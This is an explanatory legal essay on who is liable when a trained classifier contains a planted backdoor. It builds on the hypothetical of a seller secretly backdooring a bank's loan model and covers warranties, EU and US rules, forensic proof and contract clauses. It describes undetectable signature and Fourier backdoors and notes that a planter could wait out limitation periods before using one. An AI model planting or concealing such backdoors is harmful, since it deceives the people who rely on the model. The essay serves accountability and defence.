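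The other implied warranty is fitness for a particular purpose. It applies when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill. The bank hired Snoogle because it couldn't train the model itself. If an honest trainer in Snoogle's place knew that applicants would try to manipulate their forms, a model of ordinary quality could still breach this warranty by failing under slight manipulation.

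However, a bank can lose this protection by taking the precautions that make a model easier to check. According to an official comment on the Hawaii State Legislature's website, when a buyer gives detailed specifications, neither implied warranty normally applies unless it is consistent with them. The buyer instead has an express warranty that the goods will match the specifications. A bank that prescribes the architecture, data, program and seed can therefore complain if the seller departs from them, but it may have no claim if following its specifications produces a fragile model.

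### Disclaimers

Sellers can disclaim the implied warranties, and software sellers usually do. Under the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014), a disclaimer of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and, if written, must be conspicuous. A disclaimer of fitness can use general wording but must be written and conspicuous. The seller can also sell the model "as is", in which case the buyer takes the entire risk as to quality, according to the official comment. The 2022 amendments removed the UCC's examples of conspicuous text, so courts now consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a disclaimer is conspicuous.

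Express warranties are harder to disclaim. A disclaimer has no effect where it can't reasonably be read as consistent with what the seller has promised. If Snoogle's contract describes the model as free of backdoors and later disclaims "all warranties, express or implied", the description should still bind Snoogle.

An "as is" clause may therefore protect a reseller who didn't know about the backdoor. With no express promise about backdoors and no implied warranty, the bank has few grounds to sue. The clause gives less protection to whoever planted the backdoor, because a disclaimer of warranties doesn't ordinarily excuse fraud.

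### Defects the bank ought to have noticed

A buyer who examines goods before signing the contract, or refuses to, gets no implied warranty against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. According to the comment, a buyer has refused only if the seller demanded a full examination, rather than just making the goods available. The demand warns the buyer that it is taking the risk.

The defects an examination ought to reveal depend on the buyer's skill and how such goods are normally examined. A professional buying in its own field takes the risk of every defect that a professional ought to notice, while other buyers take the risk only of defects a layperson would notice. A buyer who makes a simple examination doesn't take the risk of latent defects. If the examination allows no chemical or other testing, the buyer also doesn't take the risk of defects that only such testing would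 reveal.

Applied to classifiers, this rule favours the buyer of a model with a well-hidden backdoor. If no efficient test of the model can reveal the backdoor, no examination ought to have revealed it. The buyer's position is weaker when the backdoor is cruder. An engineer who opens the model might see an unoptimised signature check, and a published scanner might catch a fixed trigger phrase. A court could expect a technology company to look for these before buying. A bank with its own machine-learning team might also find it hard to claim a layperson's standard, even though its field is lending.

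The rule also applies only to examination before the contract. In another official comment, the D.C. Council distinguishes this examination from inspection on delivery, which checks whether the seller has performed an existing contract. The bank had nothing to examine before the contract because it hired Snoogle to train a new classifier.

### After the bank has accepted the model

A buyer accepts goods by approving them after a reasonable chance to inspect, or by not rejecting them in time. The bank that tested Snoogle's model and put it into use has accepted it. Under the New York State Senate's *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (2014), the bank must therefore pay the agreed price and can no longer reject the model. To keep any remedy, it must notify Snoogle within a reasonable time after it discovers a breach or should have discovered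 it. It must also prove the breach.

Undetectability hurts the buyer most in meeting this burden of proof. The bank has to show that the backdoor probably exists, and the better Snoogle has hidden it, the less evidence the bank will find in the weights. The bank also has to prove that the breach caused its loss. If 200 borrowers defaulted, it would need to show which of them got their loans through the backdoor rather than through ordinary mistakes. According to the official comment on merchantability, a seller's care in making or selecting the goods is also relevant to whether there was a breach. An unwitting reseller could therefore present its clean scans as evidence, although they would prove little about a backdoor that scanners can't find.

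The notice rule is easier on the bank, because the period for reporting a breach doesn't start until the bank has reason to know of it. But the period may start before the bank is certain. Unexplained approvals and a suspicious pattern in the application forms could be enough for a court to decide that the bank should have discovered the breach.

Section 2-608 of the UCC lets a buyer undo an acceptance. The defect must substantially reduce the value of the goods to the buyer, and the buyer must have missed it when accepting them, either because it was hard to discover or because the seller gave assurances. Either reason could apply to the bank. The bank must act within a reasonable time after it discovers the defect, or should have, and before the goods change substantially for reasons other than their own defects. A bank that has fine-tuned the model on its own data may have changed it too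 much to return it, but could still claim damages.

If others sue the bank, such as investors who bought its bad loans, the bank can give Snoogle written notice and invite it to take part in the defence. If the notice warns of the consequences and Snoogle does not take part, Snoogle is bound by any finding of fact in that case that also matters between it and the bank. An unwitting reseller can do the same to the company that supplied the model. This saves the bank and the reseller from proving the backdoor twice.

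### Defects that the seller knew about

The sellers differ most clearly in what they knew. Under the D.C. Council's comment on the warranty of merchantability, a seller who isn't a regular dealer doesn't give that warranty, but good faith still requires them to fully disclose material hidden defects they know about.

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts model rules, proposed a similar duty for software in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*. Hillman (2010), who led the drafting, writes in *Contract Law in Context* that the institute's members approved the Principles in May 2009. Under section 3.05(b), a party who supplies software for money warrants that it "contains no material hidden defects of which the transferor was aware" at the time of supply. Williams and Weber (2011), in *The American Law Institute's Principles on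 Software Contracts and their Ramifications*, describe this as a liability that vendors can't disclaim.

The planter is liable under this rule because a backdoor is a material, hidden defect that the planter knows about. An "as is" clause wouldn't protect it. The unwitting reseller isn't liable, because it didn't know. The honest trainer's liability is less clear, since every competent developer knows that classifiers tend to have adversarial examples. If this general knowledge counted, almost every sale of a classifier would breach the rule. A more sensible reading is that the seller must know of a particular defect. Under that reading, an honest trainer who found the .99 quirk in its own tests and didn't disclose it would be liable, but one who only knew the research literature would not.

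Software companies objected to section 3.05(b). The *Principles* aren't law, though courts may follow them if persuaded. By 2015, no court had cited them as authority in a software dispute. A bank with evidence that Snoogle planted a backdoor would probably also sue for fraud. It would have to prove that the backdoor exists, that Snoogle knew about it, and that Snoogle misled the bank about it.

### Four years from delivery

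The bank may also run out of time to sue. Under the New York State Senate's *Statute of Limitations in Contracts for Sale* (2014), a buyer must sue within four years of the breach, even if they don't know the breach has happened. A breach of warranty normally occurs when the seller delivers the goods. The original contract can shorten the period to as little as one year but can't extend it.

Suppose Snoogle delivers the model in March 2027 and first uses the backdoor in June 2031. The bank's warranty claim would have expired three months earlier, before the bank suffered any harm. Snoogle could deliberately wait for the claim to expire before using the backdoor.

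The North Carolina General Assembly's *Statute of limitations in contracts for sale* sets out an exception. If a warranty explicitly covers future performance, and the buyer has to wait for that performance to discover the breach, the four-year limitation period starts when the buyer discovers the breach or should have discovered it. A promise that the model will resist certain changes until 2032 might qualify, but a promise that it "contains no backdoor" is less likely to, because it describes the model on the day of delivery.

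Courts have faced a similar problem with forged art. A warranty that a painting is authentic is also a statement about origin, which is true or false from the start and can be hard to check. The Hawaii State Legislature's case notes include a federal decision that a dealer's warranty of authenticity extended to future performance, so the buyer wasn't too late to sue. But in *Rosen v. Spanierman* (1990), where the buyers had owned the painting for nearly twenty years, a federal appeals court reached the opposite result under New York law, so a bank in New York shouldn't count on the exception.

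In New York, the time limit for a fraud claim is six years from the fraud, or two years from when the victim discovered it or could have discovered it with reasonable care, whichever is longer. This helps the bank against whoever planted the backdoor, but it has only the four years against an unwitting reseller or an honest trainer, because they deceived nobody.

A person injured by a faulty classifier may have a tort claim even without a contract. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a "product" in product liability cases. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents a federal decision in Florida about the chatbot app Character A.I. as a sign that this is changing. The bank would gain little from the change, because US courts generally don't let a buyer use product liability to recover purely financial losses.

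### Sales across borders

If the bank and Snoogle are in different countries, the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) may replace Article 2. Unless the parties exclude it, the CISG applies to sales between businesses in member countries, which include the United States and most of the European Union.

The convention covers "goods" and doesn't mention software. Courts have applied it to standard software, but it is less clear whether it covers custom programs or software that the buyer only licenses. A contract for a trained classifier may also fall outside the convention if it consists mainly of labour or services. The convention also excludes goods to be manufactured if the buyer supplies a substantial part of the necessary materials. A bank that provides all the training data has arguably supplied such a part, though it is unclear whether data counts as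 a material.

Where the convention applies, the buyer must examine the goods as soon as is practicable. CISG-online's *Art. 39 CISG* requires the buyer to describe any defect to the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or ought to have discovered it. Even if the buyer could not have discovered the defect earlier, it loses its rights if it doesn't give notice within two years of receiving the goods, unless a contractual guarantee lasts longer. Without such a guarantee, a reseller that didn't know about a backdoor is protected if the backdoor takes three years to surface.

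Under CISG-online's *Art. 40 CISG*, sellers can't rely on the rules requiring buyers to examine goods and give notice of defects if they knew of the facts behind the defect, or "could not have been unaware" of them, and didn't disclose them. This covers a seller who secretly planted a backdoor, and might also cover a reseller who ignored a public warning about the model.

The honest trainer can point to a different rule in Article 35 of the convention, which UNCITRAL, the UN body for trade law, reproduces in its case digest. The seller isn't liable under the default quality standards for a defect that the buyer knew about, or could not have been unaware of, when they made the contract. A bank with experienced engineers would struggle to argue that it was unaware of adversarial examples.

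The four-year limit may again apply to the bank's claim, even against someone who planted the backdoor. The convention has no limitation period, and Article 7 (English text from CISG-online) lets courts turn to national law for questions that the convention and its principles don't answer. The Commercial Division Blog reports a case in which the court filled this gap with the UCC's four-year limit.

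### European rules for consumers

In the European Union, the rules on proof are easiest for consumers who buy digital content. Under Directive (EU) 2019/770, if a defect becomes apparent within one year of a single delivery, the trader has to prove that the content was not defective when delivered. A trader who supplies the content or service continuously carries this burden for the whole contract period.

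A consumer who buys a photo-sorting app with a planted backdoor could use this rule against whoever planted it or against a reseller who didn't know about it, because the rule doesn't depend on the defendant's knowledge or fault. The consumer still needs a visible problem within the year, and an unused backdoor doesn't cause one. If the trainer was honest, the dispute would be about how much robustness a consumer can reasonably expect.

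The directive doesn't protect a business. When a European bank buys from a European company, the rules on warranty and proof come from the contract and from national law, which differs between countries.

### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

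The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly covers software. According to its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, this includes AI systems, whether the customer downloads the software or uses it online, and a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective.

But the bank can't claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes, and data with any professional use. Purely financial loss and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own, so a customer whom the classifier wrongly refused a loan couldn't claim either.

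The directive would apply if the same kind of backdoor were in a car. Suppose a carmaker installs Snoogle's traffic-sign classifier, someone puts a trigger on a stop sign, and the car hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can claim from both the carmaker and Snoogle. Neither can reduce its liability to the pedestrian by blaming the person who altered the sign, and no contract can limit the pedestrian's claim.

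The pedestrian still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but has more help than the bank. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
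- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- Despite the disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last of these presumptions closely fits undetectable backdoors. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity, and claimants must show that a defect is likely but don't have to explain how the AI system works. Defendants can rebut every presumption.

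The claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. If a backdoor stays unused for five years, the pedestrian could therefore still sue, although a US warranty claim would be too late.

A reseller that doesn't know about a backdoor may have to pay compensation without being able to recover the money from anyone else. The directive doesn't apply to free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer released the backdoored model this way, the volunteer isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into a product is. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it also counts as its manufacturer, and extensive fine-tuning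 could qualify as substantial modification.

### Is "nobody could have found it" a defence?

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the manufacturer actually knew.

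An unwitting reseller could present the undetectability theorems as evidence. They prove that if a lattice problem is hard, no efficient examination of the weights could have revealed a Fourier backdoor. The theorems are part of the most advanced knowledge in the world, so on its face this evidence meets the defence's requirement.

This argument has two weaknesses. The theorems cover only the examination of finished models, and someone could have discovered the tampering another way, for example by checking where the random numbers came from. The proofs also cover only particular kinds of model and give no exact guarantees for a model of a given size, so the reseller would have to show that they apply to the model it sold.

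A 1995 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggests another answer. A mineral water bottle had exploded because of a hairline crack, and the manufacturer argued that no available method could have found the crack. The court rejected this defence because the industry knew that such bottles could have hairline cracks, even if nobody could find the one in this bottle. Researchers have known since 2022 that sellers can hide undetectable backdoors in some classifiers. If courts apply the same reasoning under the new directive, a company that sells such a classifier bears the risk that it contains a backdoor.

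The company that planted the backdoor might argue that its secret key was never part of the knowledge accessible to others. A court is unlikely to accept this, because only that company could have demonstrated the defect at any time. The directive also does not affect fraud claims under national law. The defence is of little use to an honest trainer, because adversarial examples are widely known and anyone can search for them. The case against an honest trainer would depend on whether the classifier was as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

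Member States can keep existing rules that remove this defence if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new ones for specific types of product where the public interest justifies it. Who bears the risk may therefore differ between countries.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the AI Act

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, including some that product liability doesn't cover. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that Parliament's internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission withdrew it, and the official notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).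 For purely financial losses, victims still depend on contracts and national law.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model fail. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover a European version of the bank's classifier.

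These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for those on the high-risk list, such as credit scoring systems, and 2 August 2028 for those that serve as safety components in regulated products.

Someone who plants a backdoor would plainly violate Article 15. A reseller that unknowingly sells the backdoored system under its own name takes on the provider's duties, so it would have to show that it took appropriate measures against poisoned components. The honest trainer has a duty under Article 15 to address adversarial examples, which the article names as a threat, though it may have no such duty under sales law. But the meaning of "appropriate" is open to dispute, and the article doesn't require a certificate or any particular robustness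 radius.

The AI Act relies mainly on regulators and fines for enforcement, and it doesn't give the bank a right to compensation. An injured person might still use a violation to trigger the presumption of a defect under the Product Liability Directive, if the court accepts that Article 15 is a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The bank could cite a violation as evidence that the model fell short of what the contract or national law required.

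## What can be proved in a dispute, and what can a contract change?

If the bank sues Snoogle over a suspected backdoor, the default legal rules usually require the bank to prove that it exists. The bank can hire an expert to examine the weights, but if the backdoor is well hidden, the expert's findings may add very little to what the bank already suspects.

### What an inspection of the weights is worth

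Suppose that 1% of models like the bank's contain a certain backdoor, and that the expert's test wrongly flags 5% of honest models. Suppose also that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is 0.1, as in the example of a deep network with 10,000 inputs. The test's alarm rates for backdoored and honest models can't differ by more than this distance, so

$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{backdoor}] \leq \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest}] + 0.1 = 0.15.$$

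This limit holds for every test, however much computing power the expert has. The table shows the best possible result for 10,000 models, of which 100 contain the backdoor.

| Test result | Backdoored models | Honest models | Chance that a model with this result has the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 495 | 2.9% |
| Clean | 85 | 9,405 | 0.9% |

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by at most 3, because the test flags 5% of honest models and at most 15% of backdoored ones. An alarm can therefore raise the probability of a backdoor above 50%, as the bank needs, only if other evidence has already put it above 25%. A clean result does little to help Snoogle. Ordering ten tests of the same model doesn't avoid the limit, because any rule for combining their results is itself a test.

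A distance of 0.1 does leave room for a test that rarely raises an alarm but is convincing when it does. If a test flagged only 0.1% of honest models, it could in principle flag 10.1% of backdoored ones, and an alarm would raise the probability from 1% to about 50%. For their deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stricter bound that rules this out. They limit the Rényi divergence $D$, which depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the two procedures give each model. In their proof, a divergence of 0.02 implies a distance of at most 0.1. If the test flags a share $a$ of honest models, it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that the test flags at most

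$$a + \sqrt{(e^{D}-1)\,a\,(1-a)}$$

of backdoored ones. For $a$ = 0.1% and $D$ = 0.02, that is 0.55%, and an alarm raises the probability only to about 5%.

Efficient tests do even worse against the Fourier backdoor, if the underlying lattice problem is hard at that size. A test that flags 5% of honest models would also flag about 5% of backdoored ones, so the probability of a backdoor would stay at about 1% whatever the result. Inspection can give much stronger evidence of crude backdoors. If a scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, a flag would raise the probability from 1% to 47%.

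### When an activated input surfaces

The bank has a stronger case if it finds an input that activated the backdoor, perhaps while investigating a fraud. Neither Goldwasser and colleagues nor Bogdanov and colleagues discuss lawsuits, so the conclusions below are inferences from the properties they prove.

A single form is enough to prove that someone used the signature backdoor. The bank's expert takes the verification key from the model and checks the signature on the form. If the signature is valid, somebody with the signing key made it, because forging one is infeasible. The applicant can't have worked out the signature from other people's activated forms, since the backdoor is non-replicable. If investigators find a suspected signing key on one of Snoogle's computers, they can sign a new form with it and check whether the model accepts the signature.

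This evidence points to a key holder, but not necessarily to Snoogle's management. The key holder might be an employee acting alone, a thief, or the supplier of a model that Snoogle resold. The bank would still need ordinary evidence, such as emails or payments, to connect the key to a person.

The Fourier backdoor requires a pair of forms, one from before activation and one from after, and the difference between them is the key. But the key's strength is below 1, so an outsider can reverse answers with smaller changes than the key makes. The bank could therefore have made a pair with opposite answers after the dispute began, even from an honestly trained model, so opposite answers alone do not prove that the model has a backdoor.

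The expert should instead check whether the difference between the forms shifts every feature by about half a turn. Even this isn't conclusive if the model has more inputs than features. Let $G$ be the matrix of first-layer weights, with one row for each feature. The bank could look for a change $v$ that satisfies

$$Gv = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With 10,000 inputs and 1,200 features, this gives 1,200 equations in 10,000 unknowns, which a computer can solve easily. The shortest solution typically has a length of about 0.18, whereas a planted key that changes ten entries has a length of 6.3. The bank could present the shortest solution as Snoogle's secret key.

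Counting the changed fields would expose the trick. The bank's solution changes practically every field, and an exact solution generally has to change at least 1,200, whereas a planted key might change only ten. By a rough count, there are fewer than $10^{100}$ noticeably different ways to change ten of 10,000 fields by a total length of up to 100. If nobody tampered with the first layer, the chance that any given one of these changes shifts all 1,200 features to within 0.1 of a half turn is below $10^{-470}$. A pair of forms that differ in ten fields and pass this check is therefore overwhelming evidence of tampering with the first layer.

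It is weaker evidence of who used the backdoor. Anyone who has seen one such pair can activate other forms, so later activated forms aren't evidence that Snoogle activated them.

In the 2026 deep-network construction, the evidence is a pair of very different inputs with almost identical outputs. Subtracting one input from the other gives the planted vector or a multiple of it. Honestly trained networks nearly always contain such vectors too, so the vector's existence doesn't show that anyone planted it. But if lattice problems are hard, nobody could feasibly have found it from the weights alone, so whoever made the pair must have learned the secret, directly or indirectly, from someone who generated the first layer. If Snoogle has already used the vector to prove that it trained the network, it can hardly deny having known it.

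The inference fails if the network is too small or the planted vector is too strong, because an outsider could then have found the secret without Snoogle's help.

With any of these constructions, the bank could have planted the backdoor itself and then blamed Snoogle, because it has had the model file since delivery. It could have added a signature check with its own key or replaced the first layer. Both parties can prevent this dispute by signing a hash of the file on the day of delivery. If Snoogle hosts the model, the parties instead need proof that each answer came from the model they agreed on.

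### Could the failure be natural?

Snoogle will probably argue that the bank has found a natural adversarial example, which any honest classifier might have. A valid signature defeats this argument, because an honest classifier wouldn't contain a verification key unless the seller had added a watermark. Snoogle could claim that the signature check was a watermark, but it would then have to explain how a loan applicant got a signed form.

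For backdoors with no recognisable mechanism, the bank's logs may help. An outsider usually has to try many inputs to find a natural weakness, so hundreds of nearly identical applications before the successful one would support Snoogle. Success on the first attempt with an odd combination of digits would support the bank, but the bank would also have to rule out that the applicant had a copy of the model to practise on.

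The parties could also repeat the training with new random numbers and see whether the weakness returns. If they train 20 new models and none approves the suspicious form, they can be 95% confident that the agreed process produces this weakness less than 14% of the time. That counts against an innocent explanation, but it isn't proof, because rare accidents happen. If most of the new models do approve the form, Snoogle probably didn't tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights afterwards. The cause is more likely in the data or the program, though somebody could still have put it there deliberately.

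This experiment requires the original data, program and settings. The bank will have them only if the contract required someone to keep them.

### Promises about the model and its training

The simplest clause is a promise that the model is "free of backdoors". The bank can't prove a breach by inspecting a model with an undetectable backdoor, and an honest seller can't prove compliance by inspection either. A dishonest seller can make the promise as readily as an honest one. The clause is still useful because it gives the bank a claim if an activated input surfaces later. It puts little burden on an honest seller at first, but the seller takes on the risk of backdoors in components it bought from others. The contract should also define "backdoor" and list any watermark that the seller has disclosed. Otherwise, an honest seller could breach the contract by watermarking its model to protect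 it.

A promise about certified robustness is much easier to enforce. The contract could state that a particular verifier will certify at least 60% of 10,000 test images against changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Either party can run the verifier and count the certified images. The contract must also name the software version, number format and hardware.

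If Snoogle knows the test images, it can train the model to do well on them. To prevent this, the bank can give Snoogle a hash of the image list before training and reveal the images after delivery. An honest seller mainly loses accuracy to certified training and time to long verification runs. A model that meets the target may still contain backdoors that need larger changes or work on images outside the certified share.

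The parties can also agree on the training process. Snoogle commits to the data, program and settings, and the parties then generate the random seed together. If the first layer is frozen, the bank can prove a breach by regenerating that layer from the seed and finding a mismatch. For the other layers, it can use a replay of the training or a proof of training.

An honest seller has to reveal its methods or pay for proofs that keep them secret. It also can no longer freely restart training when a run goes badly. The contract should therefore include a rule for failed runs, such as deriving each new seed from the original one and recording every attempt.

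Record-keeping clauses are useful because a missing record is itself a breach that the bank can prove. Snoogle would keep the data, code, seeds, intermediate weights and access logs, while the bank would keep the delivered file and every application with its answer. The bank's records would take up little space, since a million applications of 10,000 bits each fit in 1.25 gigabytes. The bank must keep exact copies of the applications, because rounding a number or compressing an image can destroy a signature. Snoogle's records may take up far more space and may contain trade secrets or personal data, which it would have to protect for as long as a claim is possible.

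### Shifting the risk without proof of a backdoor

The contract could require Snoogle to prove that a backdoor didn't cause a suspicious failure. That would be harsh on honest sellers, who can't prove this from the weights. If the burden shifted whenever the expert's test raised an alarm, 495 of the 510 sellers who had to defend themselves (97%) would be honest.

A fairer clause would first require the bank to show that a small change to an application had reversed a decision and caused a loss. It would then let Snoogle clear itself by showing that it followed the agreed process with the joint seed. Snoogle would know from the start what evidence to keep, and couldn't produce it if it had tampered with the random numbers. An honest seller would bear the costs of the process and record-keeping clauses, and the risk of losing a case because a record went missing.

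In an indemnity, Snoogle could agree to pay for certain losses whether they came from a backdoor, a natural adversarial example or bad data, without anyone having to prove the cause. A dishonest seller would then have to pay for the harm even if nobody ever found the backdoor, which none of the other promises achieves.

The indemnity should cover only losses on loans for which the applicant actually submitted an altered form. If it covered every bad loan for which a small change to the form would have reversed the decision, Snoogle could end up insuring the bank against almost every default. Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs that, when inputs have many coordinates, a random input is very likely to be close to one that gets the opposite answer.

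An honest seller will include the expected payments in its price. If ten altered applications succeed each year and each costs the bank $20,000, the seller has to charge at least $200,000 a year more. The bank also has less reason to check its applications when the seller pays for the losses. A deductible, which leaves the bank with part of each loss, would reduce this problem. A cap on the payments would protect the seller, but if it is too low, planting a backdoor could still be profitable.

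Escrow, in which a neutral third party holds something until agreed conditions are met, makes other clauses easier to enforce. The escrow agent could hold the training records and release them only in a dispute, which would protect an honest seller's secrets better than giving the records to the bank. A hash shows that nobody has changed the deposit, but not that it was complete. An auditor could check completeness by rebuilding the model once from the deposit. The agent could also hold part of the price. For a seller that borrows at 8% a year, leaving $100,000 in escrow for four years costs about $36,000 in interest.

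Insurance matters if Snoogle can't afford to pay. But liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder caused deliberately, so Snoogle's policy might not cover a backdoor it planted. A policy of its own may protect the bank better. An insurer can't easily distinguish honest sellers from dishonest ones, so honest sellers would pay premiums that reflect the others' behaviour. The insurer would also have to consider that one backdoored base model could cause claims from many customers at once.

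### Model clauses in the European Union

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template for public bodies. The Commission describes it as a working document, not an official position. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* provides the template, a lighter version for other AI systems, and a commentary. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that private organisations can also use the clauses, so a European bank could adopt them.

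The robustness clause would be hard to enforce without further detail, because the supplier promises an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity. The parties have to write the required accuracy levels in Annex G and the robustness and security measures in Annex H. The template for Annex H suggests measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, where appropriate. But it refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't obviously cover a supplier that plants a backdoor itself. Sanchez-Graells doubts, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, that model clauses can improve much until somebody invests in a library of well-developed options for each annex.

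The template is stronger on evidence. The supplier must describe its training methods and data, disclose pre-trained components from other companies, and provide dated and signed test reports. It must test the system against thresholds set in advance, and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. An optional clause on explaining individual decisions also gives the buyer access to the source code and datasets.

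The buyer can order an audit once a year or after a substantial modification, and the supplier must let the auditor interview staff and visit its premises. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit finds a breach. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects by the buyer's deadline is automatically in default. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier can't charge extra for most of its other work under the clauses, so an honest supplier has to include that work in its price.

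The requirements leave out some of the evidence that matters for backdoors. The list of required documents doesn't include random seeds. The system has to log events that help identify certain risks and substantial modifications, but it doesn't have to keep an exact copy of every input. Buyers can get real-time access to the logs only if they include an optional clause in the contract.

The supplier's indemnity covers claims by third parties over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights. It doesn't cover the bank's own losses from bad loans. The template is a schedule to a larger contract, and the parties have to settle general liability in that contract.

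### US federal procurement terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, issued a new AI clause on 28 September 2026. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule.

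An earlier draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to contracts for all "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause applies only if a large language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause therefore probably would not protect a federal agency that bought an ordinary classifier like Snoogle's.

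For language models, the contractor promises only "reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate and objective. A breach of this promise would be hard to prove, as would a breach of the European promise of "appropriate" robustness. But the government can run its own automated tests and suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop. Suspension doesn't require proof of a defect, so it is a practical response to a suspected backdoor. However, it doesn't compensate the agency for earlier losses, and an honest contractor could lose business over a false alarm.

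The contractor must also provide an audit trail with a summary of the system's recorded steps. MeriTalk reports that the contractor has 72 hours to notify the agency after learning of a material violation or discovering a security incident that may affect government data. This requirement helps when an honest contractor discovers a backdoor, but a contractor that planted one would be unlikely to report it. Mondaq notes that the clause excludes logs and metadata from the "data outputs" that count as government data, so an agency that wants complete logs as evidence should ask for them separately.

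Resellers carry more of the risk. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may have to meet the requirements even when they don't control the underlying model. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's breach, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the value of the affected order. An honest contractor can plan for that amount, but the damage from a backdoor could be far larger.

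A vendor's standard terms can weaken what the parties negotiate. Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026) notes that purchases through GSA's standing contracts typically include the vendor's standard commercial terms, and software sellers usually disclaim implied warranties. The bank's contract with Snoogle should therefore state whether the contract or Snoogle's standard terms prevail if the two conflict.

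A bank that used the European template could write its own Annex H. The annex could name the verifier, the radius and the method of choosing test images. It could also set out how the parties will generate the seed and require both parties to sign a hash of the delivered file. The template's audit and default clauses would then apply to promises that an auditor can check.
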